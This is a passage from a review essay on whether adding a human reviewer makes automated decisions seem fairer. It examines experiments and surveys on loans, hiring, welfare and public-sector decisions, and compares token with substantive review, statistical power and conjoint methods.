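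Yurrita and colleagues planned the tests of ability and benevolence in advance, but the fairness result comes from an exploratory mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate judgement. Perceived ability accounted for an estimated 1.40 points of the fairness gain, and perceived integrity, in a separate analysis, accounted for 1.23. The whole gain was only 1.25 points, so the two estimates must largely overlap. The study randomly assigned who read about a civil servant but could not assign how able participants thought the decision-maker was, so someone who found the process fair for another reason may simply have given higher ratings on everything.

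In an analysis of all three judgements together, ability and integrity each predicted fairness, but benevolence did not. That fits the idea that people want a person who can get the decision right rather than one who shows concern for them. But I would not put much weight on this result as a test between theories, because the same people gave all three ratings within a few minutes and the same manipulation affected all three.

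### What small groups can detect

These experiments split a small number of participants among many versions of a vignette, so their results might conflict only because of noise. The small groups make comparisons between single versions less reliable, but they have less effect on the estimate of the overall effect of adding a human, which uses data from every participant.

The precision of any comparison depends on the number of people on each side. In standard deviations, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly

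margin = 1.96 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. The table applies this to the three experiments, assuming that chance divided people about equally. The last column compares two versions that are identical except for the human.

| Experiment | People | Versions | People per version | Margin, everyone with a human against everyone without | Margin, one version against its twin |
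|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters qualification | 579 | 96 | 6 | ±0.16 | ±1.1 |
| Loan | 267 | 24 | 11 | ±0.24 | ±0.8 |
| Holiday lets | 223 | 8 | 28 | ±0.26 | ±0.5 |

The overall comparisons are reasonably precise, but those between single versions are nearly useless. For example, the loan experiment could detect the effect of adding a supervisor to a house loan decision with an explanation and no appeal only if that effect was enormous. Tests of whether one feature alters the effect of another have intermediate precision. Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that the supervisor mattered more for a house loan than for a holiday loan, but the margin of error on that difference is about half a standard deviation.

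The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.25, the default in their software. For two groups, this is a difference of half a standard deviation. Because they were testing eleven hypotheses, they required a *p*-value below 0.0045. At that threshold, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations would have reached significance only about one time in nine.

Differences of that size are plausible. In Newman and colleagues' study, replacing a whole HR team with an algorithm changed university employees' ratings by even less, and adding a supervisor who sees some cases should have a smaller effect than replacing the decision-maker. The loan experiment is good evidence that this supervisor had no large effect on the average reader, but only weak evidence about whether there was a small one.

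The Bayes factor of 7.43 in favour of no effect has the same limitation. If the alternative hypothesis predicts modest effects, spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, a rough recalculation from the published result gives a factor of about 1.9, which is close to inconclusive. The evidence therefore counts heavily against a big improvement but hardly at all against a slight one.

However, small samples alone can't explain the conflict. The interval in the Masters experiment has an upper limit of 0.31 points, while the gain in the holiday-let experiment was 1.25 points on a scale of the same length. Differences between the experiments must account for most of that gap.

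### Does the person have to decide?

Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the person's role explains it. They say earlier researchers mostly described a person supervising a machine, whereas the civil servant used the machine's output as advice and made the decision. People may see a decision as fairer when a human makes it, but little or no fairer when a human only supervises the machine.

The idea fits the views of participants in the loan experiment who wanted a human to decide every application, and of the landlords who talked about officials at the moment of decision. It also follows from the individual-treatment theory, in which a reviewer helps by weighing what the system left out. And it improves on the explanation Yurrita and colleagues proposed in 2023, that people think of a decision-maker as either human or not human. On that view, the supervised loan system counted as not human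 because the algorithm made the first prediction. But the algorithm also went first in the holiday-let experiment, where the human received plenty of credit, so if people do classify decisions this way, they seem to go by who acts last.

The difficulty is that the experiments differ in much else.

| | Masters qualification | Loan | Holiday lets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Considers each result; the last word is unclear | Decides the low-confidence cases | Decides every case |
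| Who runs the process | An online platform | A bank | A city government |
| What is at stake | A qualification for the participant | A loan for Kim | A warning to a property owner |
| How participants learned about it | Text and a quiz | Text | Text, a diagram and a worked example |
| Fairness measure | Average of six items | Average of seven items on procedure | One item, after 17 about the decision-maker |
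| Effect of adding the person | 0.09 points, not significant | None detected | 1.25 points |

Any of the differences in the other rows could have contributed to the result in the last one. A warning letter accuses someone of breaking the law, and people may want a human involved in an accusation more than in a loan refusal. Yurrita and colleagues point out that a rejected borrower can try another bank, while nobody can choose another city government. The diagram and worked example probably made the civil servant harder to overlook than staff mentioned in a sentence. The Masters experiment also ran earlier, in early 2019. The researchers registered their plan for the holiday-let experiment in December 2023, after a year in which chatbots had made AI far more familiar.

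The order of the questions may matter just as much. Participants in the holiday-let experiment rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity on 17 items, and explained their ratings in writing, before answering the question about fairness. By then they had spent several minutes thinking about who was deciding. Kim's participants went straight to questions about explanations and procedures. Yurrita and colleagues give the difference in method as a second possible reason for their result.

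The three roles are also less distinct than their labels suggest. The bank employee makes the final decision on every case that reaches them, and differs from the civil servant in how many cases they see. The contrast between deciding and supervising may therefore be a contrast between looking at every file and looking at a few. If so, a bank could keep its system in charge and still satisfy applicants by having someone check every result.

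The Masters experiment offers some evidence against that alternative, because the staff there considered every case and the ratings hardly changed. But it also fits poorly with the original explanation. Only participants who had the algorithm alone read that it made "the final decision", so a careful reader among the others could have concluded that the staff made it. If having a human decide raises ratings by more than a point, the ratings should have risen at least somewhat.

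Nagtegaal's study is even harder to classify. In one passage, Yurrita and colleagues describe the human in it as evaluating the algorithm's output, which would make the algorithm an adviser. In another, they group it with studies in which the human mainly supervises. If the first description is right, Nagtegaal had already found mixed results when a human decided with an algorithm's advice, so having a human decide is not enough by itself to make decisions seem fairer.

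Newman and colleagues' experiment on annual bonuses supports the explanation better than any comparison between separate studies, because it varied only how the HR team and the algorithm divided the work, and the ratings depended on which of them led. But when the team supervised, it could adjust the algorithm's figures only slightly, so people may have discounted the team because it had little power rather than because it was supervising.

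To separate these possibilities, an experiment must vary the person's role, the share of cases they see and their power to change the result, while keeping everything else fixed. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much a human contributed within one experiment, and choice experiments can vary the person's role in the same way. Yurrita and colleagues expect their result to carry over to other decisions as long as the human has a comparable say. For Kim, this implies that a loan officer who reads an automated score and then refuses the loan should seem clearly fairer than a system that refuses it alone, which an experiment could test.

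Public data from the loan experiment also allow an easier check. Its questionnaire ended the fairness ratings with a single question about overall fairness, much like the one in the holiday-let experiment. Yurrita and colleagues used the answers to study how the different kinds of fairness relate to one another, not to test the effect of the supervisor, but anyone could now use them to test whether the supervisor affected overall fairness. If the supervisor made no difference on this measure either, the choice of questionnaire becomes a less likely reason for the conflict between the experiments, and the person's role a somewhat more likely one.

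## Experiments that compare token with substantive review

How much work the reviewer does may matter to Kim, as well as the reviewer's formal role. Do people find a decision fairer when they know that somebody will examine the case properly? And if nobody informs them, can they tell whether somebody did?

Researchers need different experiments to test whether people value substantive review and whether they can detect it. They can test the first by describing token and substantive reviews to participants and comparing the fairness ratings. Testing the second requires varying the review itself while showing participants only what an applicant would see, such as a letter. If people value substantive review but can't recognise it, an organisation could get the same fairness ratings from a token reviewer at much lower cost.

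### How much difference the review makes

The earlier formula for a reviewer's net gain assumed a reviewer who checks every case. Suppose instead that the reviewer reads a share *r* of *N* cases, catching a share *c* of the errors in those files and wrongly reversing a share *f* of the right decisions. If the system's error rate is *e*, the number of wrong decisions that remain is

Errors left = *N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*) + *N* × (1 − *e*) × *r* × *f*

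The first term counts the system's errors that survive review, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer adds.

If a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 10% wrong, there are 100 errors without review. A token reviewer who reads 5% of the files, catches 30% of the errors in them and never reverses a correct decision leaves 98.5 errors. A reviewer who reads every file, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct decisions leaves 85. The table shows results for these same invented reviewers at different system error rates.

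| System's error rate | Errors with no review | With token review | With full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 98.5 | 85 |
| 20% | 200 | 197 | 120 |
| 30% | 300 | 295.5 | 155 |

Token review makes almost no difference at any error rate. Here, full review again reduces the total number of errors only when the system is wrong in more than about 8% of cases. At an error rate of 10%, 85 errors remain after full review, and the reviewer introduced 45 of them. Full review would reduce the total at lower error rates if the reviewer were more cautious and reversed a decision only when the mistake was obvious.

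The same figures show why token review is hard to spot from outside. At an error rate of 10%, the token reviewer overturns between one and two decisions in 1,000, and the full reviewer overturns 105. Even under full review, then, 895 of the 1,000 applicants get the system's original result. Suppose Kim thinks token and full review are equally likely, and then learns that the reviewer upheld the system's rejection. This should raise Kim's probability of token review only from 50% to about 53%. If Kim instead saw 20 randomly chosen cases, all upheld, that probability should rise to about 90%. An auditor or journalist with access to the bank's records could therefore learn much more from the override rate than a single applicant can from one decision, provided they also had some idea of how often the system was wrong.

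### When people know how much the reviewer does

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach ran the experiment that comes closest to comparing token with substantive review. They recruited 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk and randomly gave each of them one of four arrangements to judge:

- a person analyses the case material and decides;
- an algorithm assesses the case, and a person always carries out their own analysis as well before deciding;
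- an algorithm assesses the case, and the decision usually rests on that assessment alone, though a person sometimes carries out their own analysis;
- the algorithm decides, and nobody can override it.

Each participant read about the same arrangement in three public-sector settings. A senior police officer chose whether to order body searches in an area at risk of violent assaults, a school's admissions board selected applicants likely to graduate, and a case manager placed refugees where they were likely to find work. Participants rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 to 7 without learning how any case turned out.

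In both arrangements that combined a person with an algorithm, the person had discretion over the final decision, so formal authority was the same and only the amount of work differed. The holiday-let and loan experiments could not separate authority from the amount of work.

| Arrangement | Fairness, all settings | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Perceived accuracy, all settings |
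|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person always does their own analysis | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Person alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Person usually follows the algorithm | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.83 |

People who read that a person always analysed the case rated the procedure 0.36 points fairer than people who read that the person usually followed the algorithm. So people value the extra work when they know about it, but the effect is small. The difference is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, assuming a standard deviation of 1.55, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach do in their calculations. They also report a rank-based effect size, *r*, for which 0.1 conventionally counts as small. For this comparison, *r* is 0.121. Between a person always analysing the case and the algorithm deciding alone, *r*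 is 0.155, and between a person always analysing the case and a person deciding alone, it is 0.086.

A person who usually followed the algorithm still scored 0.20 points higher than the algorithm alone (*r* = 0.044), about a third of the 0.56 points that constant analysis added. The description that participants read would fit a case manager who carefully examines one file in five and accepts the algorithm's assessment in the rest, which most people would call spot-checking rather than token review. The result therefore may not mean that people give token reviewers too much credit, even though token review in the invented example above achieved only a tenth of the error reduction of full review at an error rate of 10%. A reviewer who opens files without reading them might have scored lower.

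The loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues was too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.20 points, which is only about 0.13 standard deviations. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) takes a null result like theirs to suggest that the mere presence of human oversight may not be enough to make a decision seem fairer, but such a result is also compatible with a slight benefit from occasional review.

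#### Three ratings from each person

Confidence in that slight benefit depends on whether the ratings are treated as independent. The 1,598 participants gave 4,794 ratings, and the main tests treat every rating as a separate observation. Ratings from the same person tend to be alike, and ignoring this makes *p*-values too small.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach check for the problem in an appendix by averaging each participant's three ratings and repeating the comparisons. Constant analysis is still rated higher than each of the other three arrangements (*p* < 0.001), but the evidence for differences among those three is weaker. When a person who usually follows the algorithm is compared with the algorithm alone, the *p*-value rises from 0.031 to 0.195 on the same rank test, although a *t*-test on the averages gives 0.046. When a person alone is compared with the algorithm alone, the *p*-value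 rises from below 0.001 to 0.087 on the rank test, while the *t*-test gives 0.015.

In a regression that allows for repeated ratings, the estimated benefit is 0.20 points for occasional review (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.39) and 0.56 points for constant analysis (0.38 to 0.75). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people prefer a reviewer who looks at everything, but much weaker evidence that a reviewer who looks at a few cases is better than none.

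#### Why people preferred constant analysis

Participants also rated how accurately the decision-maker would judge each case. They expected the most accuracy when a person always did their own analysis alongside the algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach estimate that perceived accuracy accounts for a considerable part of this arrangement's advantage over a person alone, as the correctability theory predicts.

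Perceived accuracy does not explain why participants rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a person alone. They thought the two were about equally accurate (4.83 for the algorithm and 4.90 for the person, *p* = 0.223), and the mediation analysis showed no significant path through accuracy for the difference in fairness. These participants, at least, therefore had some other reason for objecting to full automation.

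The mediation analysis compares the arrangements with a person deciding alone, so it doesn't directly compare constant with occasional human analysis. The regressions in the appendix give a rough estimate of how much perceived accuracy contributes to the difference between those two. Controlling for it shrinks the gap in perceived fairness by about a third, averaged over the three settings. The standing and individual-treatment theories could each explain the rest.

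This division is only approximate because the same people rated fairness and accuracy one after the other. A single question also measures a belief imprecisely, so controlling for the answer removes too little of the belief's influence.

The experiment also can't rule out that people simply like second opinions, since every case receives two assessments when a person always does their own analysis. The policing results are consistent with this explanation. An officer alone scored 4.51 and an algorithm alone 4.50, but the two together scored 5.02. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that the officer's low score reflects a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses such as the murder of George Floyd. Participants who distrusted the officer may have wanted the algorithm to check the officer as much as they wanted the officer to check the algorithm. In school admissions, where a whole board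 decided, adding the algorithm made no significant difference (5.15 against 5.29, *p* = 0.211). An experiment would need a version with two officers or two independent algorithms to find out whether people want a human reviewer or just a second assessment.

The participants were onlookers, but they also rated how much they would want each procedure if the decision concerned them personally. The pattern was much the same, with constant analysis scoring about 0.4 points higher than occasional analysis on a seven-point scale. Kim might well share this preference but might have difficulty acting on it, because banks do not usually disclose that their officers follow the algorithm most of the time.

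### Who has the last word

A reviewer can work hard on a case without making the final decision. Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Who should be first?*, using two-round selection procedures in which an AI screened candidates and managers made the final choice, or the reverse.

In the first experiment, 134 American employees read about job interviews. They rated the fairness of the procedure at 3.28 out of 5 when managers handled the last round and 2.80 when the AI did, a difference of half a standard deviation. In the second, 183 employees in China read about promotions, and the corresponding ratings were 3.55 and 3.06, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. These effects are larger than that of the reviewer's workload in the public-sector experiment, though the samples were smaller and the settings different.

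Jiang and colleagues argue that the final round gives more power over a candidate's success, and that people think an AI lacks the ability to match that power. So in the promotion experiment they also varied how they described the AI's ability. Some participants read that it rarely missed information related to future performance, and others that it could assess candidates on only a few aspects. When the AI was described as limited, putting it in the final round lowered perceived fairness by an estimated 0.64 points through the perceived mismatch between its power and ability. The estimate was 0.13 points when the AI was described as able, with a confidence interval that included zero.

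This fits the idea that people want a person in control mainly to protect them from a system's weaknesses. But the measure of how well power matched ability correlated with fairness at 0.85 in the interview experiment and 0.72 in the promotion experiment, so participants may have been giving nearly the same opinion twice. The estimates also cover only the part of the effect that passes through this measure, so the order of the rounds may still matter when the AI is good.

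In the order participants preferred, the AI goes first, so anyone it wrongly rejects never meets a manager. Managers can correct the AI's mistakes only by turning down candidates the AI should not have passed. A job seeker who feared being wrongly rejected by a machine might prefer to meet the managers first, although the AI could still reject them later. Participants judged the whole procedure before anyone had failed either round, and may have pictured themselves reaching the end.

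Giving a person the final say therefore seems to make a decision seem fairer, even when a person is actively involved in both versions. It could have the same effect with a token reviewer, who by definition often has the final say but rarely uses it. Neither experiment tests this, because the managers in both versions conducted a real assessment.

### When nobody describes the reviewer's work

Most organisations that advertise human oversight say very little about it. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, tested a similarly short description. They studied perceived legitimacy rather than fairness, asking people how far they agreed that a government decision was legitimate, on a slider from −100 to 100.

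In one survey, 294 Mechanical Turk workers each rated 30 short vignettes in which a computer program made a decision about road repairs, school funding, police patrols, health services or parole. The vignettes varied the source of the data, the share of decisions that were wrong (from 10% to 50%), and whether the organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision, notified citizens that a program made it, or did neither. Another 305 workers rated the same decisions made by a group of people.

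| Who decides and what the organisation does | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional to oversee it | 8.94 |
| Program, with notice to citizens | −3.86 |
| Group of people | −8.72 |
| Program, with neither oversight nor notice | −26.39 |

In a regression that adjusts for the other features, the overseer adds about 11 points compared with notice and 34 compared with neither. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the error rate subtracts about 11 points. On these estimates, a program that has an overseer and is wrong 40% of the time should seem about as legitimate as one that has neither oversight nor notice and is wrong 10% of the time.

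That would be a remarkably large effect for one sentence. The vignettes did not describe what the overseer read, how long they took or whether they could change anything. If people will accept a 40% error rate merely because a professional is present, a token reviewer should be very effective at increasing acceptance.

That reading calls for caution. Participants learned the error rate before they learned that an overseer had been hired, so many may have assumed the overseer would reduce future errors. The vignettes do not make clear whether the errors had occurred despite the oversight. The version without an overseer or notice also told participants that the organisation provided neither, which sounds like an admission of negligence. This probably exaggerates the 34-point gap and makes the 11-point advantage over notice a better guide. Each person also rated 30 vignettes in a row, and the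 sentence about the overseer was one of the few things that changed between them, which would make it more noticeable than it is in a letter from a public agency.

The sample vignettes in the appendix describe the overseer as a privacy professional, while an example in the main text says only that the person is a professional. A privacy specialist would normally check how an agency handles personal data and would have no particular competence to decide who should leave prison. If participants read the longer wording and noticed this, the gain looks even more like a response to having any human involved. But participants who skimmed it may have imagined a parole expert who reads every file.

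The overseer helped more when decisions were more important, the opposite of what Waldman and Martin expected. Compared with notice, the overseer added 2 points for road repairs, which was not significant, but 13 for health services, 17 for police patrols and 19 for parole. Either people want a careful check where mistakes do the most damage, or they want a human being to take part in serious decisions regardless of what that person achieves. An experiment that described the overseer's work could distinguish these explanations, but this one left participants to imagine it.

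The public-sector experiment on fairness gives a basis for guessing what participants assumed when they read about an unspecified overseer. People distinguish between a reviewer who always analyses the case and one who usually follows the algorithm when the description contrasts the two. If the participants had assumed token review, the overseer should have added little. They seem to have assumed something better, although the two experiments measure different reactions on different scales.

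### When people learn that the review is token

An organisation that relies on this generous assumption is at risk if the truth comes out. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, described such a situation to 1,198 people in Britain, in an experiment on how citizens react when governments hand tasks to AI. Each participant read one vignette about tax returns, one about welfare applications and one about bail. In some vignettes, officials did the work. In others, an AI system did much of it, with benefits such as faster refunds. The rest added a paragraph to this AI version about one of three problems: dependency, contestability or assessability.

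The dependency paragraphs for taxes and bail described reviewers who had lost the competence to review. In the tax paragraph, the government had laid off many of its auditors, and the remaining specialists could hardly check or correct the AI. When the system made errors with self-employed people, nobody had the expertise to find the cause. In the bail paragraph, judges had come to defer to the AI's risk scores, and new judges learned mainly how to interpret them.

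The contestability paragraph for taxes described token review even more directly. An auditor officially had to sign every assessment, but staff cuts had left the auditor with too many to read, and the auditor had become "a mere rubber stamp". The welfare version was similar. The assessability paragraph was instead about the secrecy of the AI's criteria and reasoning.

Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over its decisions, each from 1 to 7.

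| What participants read | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Learning about dependency lowered trust by about a point compared with the description of benefits alone, and left it well below its level when officials did the work. The result was nearly the same for contestability. In the tax vignettes, which explicitly mention the rubber stamp, trust was 0.98 points lower than with benefits alone and the sense of lost control was 1.09 points higher.

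These effects are large, and they suggest that a government could be harmed if citizens discover that its reviewers approve every automated recommendation. However, they do not isolate how much people dislike token review. The tax paragraph about the rubber stamp also described job cuts, an AI that handled the first round of objections, and an expensive lawsuit as the only way to reach a human, and it ended by describing the whole system as a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus. Participants could have objected to any of these.

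The secrecy paragraph does not mention rubber-stamping, yet it lowered trust by just as much, so participants may have been reacting to bad news about government AI in general. To isolate the effect of token review, Wuttke and colleagues would have needed a version with the same AI, proposals, staff and right of appeal, but with auditors who examined each assessment before signing it. They wanted instead to test whether awareness of the risks of delegation erodes trust and perceived control. They also measured trust in the government as a whole, which a single unfair procedure might affect only slightly.

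In a smaller pre-test with 301 people, participants did draw the intended conclusions. The dependency paragraph made them more likely to agree that the government could no longer function effectively without AI, and the contestability paragraph made them less confident that they could challenge an unfair decision. The second belief is close to the correctability item in the fairness questionnaire. The researchers did not ask for fairness ratings, which would probably have fallen as well.

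### Whether people can detect token review

None of these experiments tests whether people can detect token review when nobody tells them about it. In the experiments on workload, order and dependency, participants read the relevant facts in the description. In the legitimacy experiment, they had nothing to detect because they read nothing about how the overseer behaved. None of the experiments separately varies how long a reviewer spends on a case, how often the reviewer overrides the system or how competent the reviewer is. The dependency vignettes involve competence and the rubber-stamp vignettes involve time, but both also change many other things.

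In a direct test, participants would receive decisions that had gone through either token or substantive review, and half of each group would learn which kind it was. Suppose the ratings came out as follows, with invented figures for the uninformed groups.

| | Token review | Substantive review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants know which kind they got | 4.84 | 5.20 | 0.36 |
| Participants do not know | 5.10 | 5.15 | 0.05 |

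The 0.36-point difference would measure how much people value substantive review, and the 0.05-point difference would measure how much of that value they perceive from the decision alone. With these numbers, an organisation could switch to token review with almost no loss in perceived fairness if it did not disclose the change. Disclosing it would lower perceived fairness by about a quarter of a point.

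If uninformed participants' fairness ratings differed only slightly between token and substantive review, the ratings alone would not show whether participants had failed to notice the kind of review or had noticed and not cared. Comparing them with the informed groups would help, as would asking participants at the end to guess whether someone had examined the case. If their guesses were no better than chance, they could not detect token review. With a standard deviation of 1.55, measuring the difference to within 0.1 points either way would take about 1,850 people in each group, which is more than took part in the whole public-sector experiment.

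The experiment would also need realistic material. An applicant who gets a single decision cannot observe the override rate, but may have other clues. A reviewer who phones with a question has evidently opened the file, and a letter that mentions the overtime on the applicant's March payslip suggests that somebody read it. A rejection forty seconds after an appeal suggests that no person reviewed it. These clues are unreliable because an organisation can imitate most of them. It can delay the email, add a reviewer's name at the bottom and have software write the paragraph about the payslip. A phone call in which the reviewer asks about something missing from the form, and then changes the result, is harder to fake.

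People might therefore easily detect careless token review but rarely notice it when it is well disguised. An experiment that used only crude examples would overstate applicants' ability to detect token review. The best material would be real letters from reviewers whose time on each file the researchers had recorded, so that neither the researchers nor the participants would have to imagine what token review looks like from the outside.

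## Surveys and choice experiments on human involvement and accuracy

In surveys, most people have objections to computers making important decisions about individuals. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 5,000 Americans by RAND, a research organisation, using a sample meant to represent the US population. 81% agreed that "some decisions about individuals are too important to be made by AI algorithms", and 72% agreed that using AI algorithms to make decisions about individuals "requires greater oversight".

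The second statement doesn't mention a human reviewer, so some respondents may have had a regulator or an auditor in mind. Respondents had also just read two stories about decisions that went badly. In one, an employer turned down a well-qualified job applicant after a video interview. In the other, a state agency wrongly refused someone unemployment benefits on suspicion of fraud. The survey randomly varied whether people or an AI made each decision. About 57% of those who read about people both times wanted greater oversight of AI, compared with 80% of those who read about AI both times. The stories changed the answer by about 23 points, so the figure of 72% reflects the questionnaire as much as settled opinion.

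Respondents also thought the process in the stories was less fair when an AI made the decision. When an AI rejected the job applicant, 65% thought the process unfair, compared with 23% when human-resources staff rejected the applicant. For the benefit claim, the figures were 70% and 42%. The employer said that the interview would assess qualities such as friendliness and politeness, which many people may doubt an algorithm can judge. The survey did not test whether having a person check the AI's decision would have made it seem fairer. Most respondents thought that people decide more accurately than algorithms, but a slight majority thought that algorithms are less biased.

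According to Wang and colleagues, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found in 2023 that most Americans oppose letting AI make final hiring decisions, and that roughly two in three would rather not apply to employers that let AI assist with hiring. People who need a job may be more willing to apply. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers how likely they were to apply to employers that use AI in hiring, and the average answer was 3.24 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint. The same people averaged only 2.85 when asked whether such an employer has the right to make hiring decisions this way.

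Much of what researchers know about public attitudes to AI comes from asking people directly. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies, of which nearly 60% used surveys and only 12% used survey experiments. They report that people tend to support AI more when it adds to human abilities than when it replaces human judgement. This suggests that people would prefer a person to decide with a system's help, though a general attitude doesn't show how much the person's involvement matters to them.

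### What people think a human would add

Interviews give a better idea of what people miss when a computer decides. Binns and colleagues asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about fictional cases in which a computer had refused a loan or a promotion, raised a car insurance premium, moved a passenger off an overbooked flight or frozen a bank account. One participant complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". Another objected that an explanation based on the success rates of similar people was "reducing a human being to a percentage". This participant added that an earlier borrower might have failed to repay because of a terminal illness, which the bank's comparison would not show.

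These complaints fit the theories about control, standing and individual treatment. However, participants also suggested remedies other than a human reviewer. One wanted the bank to consider the applicant's credit score, and another suggested asking more questions or making the algorithm more complicated. A participant who read that a slightly smaller loan would have succeeded thought the bank had done the right thing by refusing and offering alternatives. Some of the demand for a human may therefore be a demand for better information or a useful explanation, which an automated system could also provide.

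The participants were young (29 on average), 15 of the 19 had a degree, and every case ended badly for the person concerned. The interviews are a good source of reasons, but they can't show how common each one is or what people would give up to have a human involved.

### What people give up for a human

Survey questions about human review usually don't require respondents to accept its drawbacks. Someone asked whether a person should check a bank's decision can say yes without waiting longer, paying a higher interest rate or risking a worse decision. They can also imagine a careful expert rather than a reviewer rushing through hundreds of files. Support in these surveys therefore includes everyone who sees any value in review, but if applicants had to accept the drawbacks, only those who thought the benefits outweighed them would want it.

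In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch presented 3,971 Americans on Mechanical Turk with one of four situations involving a loan application, a place in a clinical trial, a disputed traffic fine or a coffee shop's prize draw for a gift card. The survey randomly assigned the decision to a human or an algorithm and described the price, speed and error rate of each. Respondents could then keep their assigned decision-maker or switch to the other.

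Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm, but this share depended heavily on whether the algorithm was cheaper, more generous or faster. It was cheaper or more generous in half of the versions and faster in half, while the human never had either advantage. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a summary for general readers, Bambauer and Risch still take the overall result as a sign that "moral panics over algorithms are overstated".

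| | Same speed | Algorithm faster |
|---|---|---|
| Same price | 38% | 47% |
| Algorithm cheaper or more generous | 57% | 66% |

The overall figure of 52.2% is roughly the average of these four. If the algorithm had been cheaper in only a quarter of the versions and faster in only a quarter, the same preferences would have put the average share choosing the algorithm at about 45%, and the main finding would have been that most people want a human. The 52.2% therefore does not contradict the surveys. When price and speed were equal, 62% chose the human, but only a minority did when the algorithm's terms were better.

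Fear of mistakes explains only part of the preference for a human. With everything else equal, 65% of respondents chose the human when error rates were unknown, and 60% still did when they learned that both decision-makers had low error rates. When the two differed in accuracy, about three-quarters chose the more accurate one. The share choosing an error-prone algorithm over an accurate human rose from 17% when the price was the same to 34% when the algorithm offered a better deal.

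The initial assignment also affected people's choices. At equal price and speed, 48% of those assigned to the algorithm kept it, but only 28% of those assigned to the human switched to the algorithm. A bank that decides automatically and offers a human on request might therefore receive far fewer requests than it would expect from a survey.

All the costs were hypothetical, and the participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who earn money online and may be unusually comfortable with algorithms. A larger limitation for the study of human review is that participants had to choose either a human or an algorithm, whereas a bank that adds a human reviewer normally keeps its automated system.

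### How a conjoint experiment weighs human involvement

A conjoint experiment can include combinations, and it makes respondents weigh a human against other things that they want. Wang and colleagues showed each of their job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system they would prefer to be evaluated by. Every system had six features, and the software set each feature at random. In one pair, the choice was between these two:

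| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | AI suggests, human decides |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
| Explanation | None | Meaningful explanation |
| Human evaluation on request from the start | Available | Available |
| Human re-review after a rejection | Available | Available |
| Independent bias audit | Not available | Not available |

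Someone who prefers system B gives up a lot of accuracy, but this one choice doesn't reveal whether the human or the explanation made up for it. The answer comes from combining 15,352 choices. Because the features vary independently, systems with a human have, on average, the same error rates, explanations and appeals as systems without one. Any difference in how often people choose them must therefore come from the human. Researchers call this difference the average marginal component effect:

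effect of a human = average of [Pr(chosen | human decides) − Pr(chosen | AI decides alone)]

The average covers all combinations of the other features and all the rival systems. Respondents chose 60.4% of the systems in which the AI made suggestions and a human decided, and 32.0% of those in which the AI decided alone, a difference of 28.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues estimated the effects together in a regression, which adjusts for small chance imbalances, and found a difference of 28.7 points.

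| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the probability of choice (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests and human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 | 27.3 to 30.1 |
| AI screens and human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 | 24.4 to 27.1 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 | |
| Human re-review after rejection (appeal) | 15.6 | 14.5 to 16.7 |
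| Human evaluation on request (opt-out) | 12.9 | 11.8 to 14.0 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 | 11.8 to 13.9 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | 5.8 to 7.9 |

These effects allow a rough forecast of how job seekers would choose between the two systems above. System B gains 28.7 points from the human and 12.8 from the explanation, while system A gains 28.5 from making fewer mistakes. The other three features are the same in both. If the effects add up, B's 13-point advantage raises its share from 50% to about 63% of job seekers. Without the explanation, they would divide almost equally. Adding the effects works only for fairly well-matched systems, because comparing the best possible system with the worst this way gives a probability well above 100%.

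Putting a human in charge therefore changed choices about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the effects as rates of exchange, partly because an average mixes how many people want a feature with how strongly they want it, so the result doesn't show that a typical job seeker would accept triple the error rate to have a human in charge. Still, the preference seems widespread: 77% of respondents chose systems with a human at a higher rate than systems without one, although this measure is noisy because each person made only eight choices. The effect of putting a human in charge was about as large among people whom an AI had already evaluated for a job (26.9 points) as among the rest (28.2).

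A conjoint experiment only partly solves the problem of offering respondents human review with no drawback. Respondents sometimes had to accept more errors or give up an appeal to get human review, but it never meant a longer wait or another form to fill in. The experiment therefore shows how much human involvement matters compared with the other features in the table. Applicants could value human review less if an employer takes six weeks to complete it.

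### Which human role job seekers prefer

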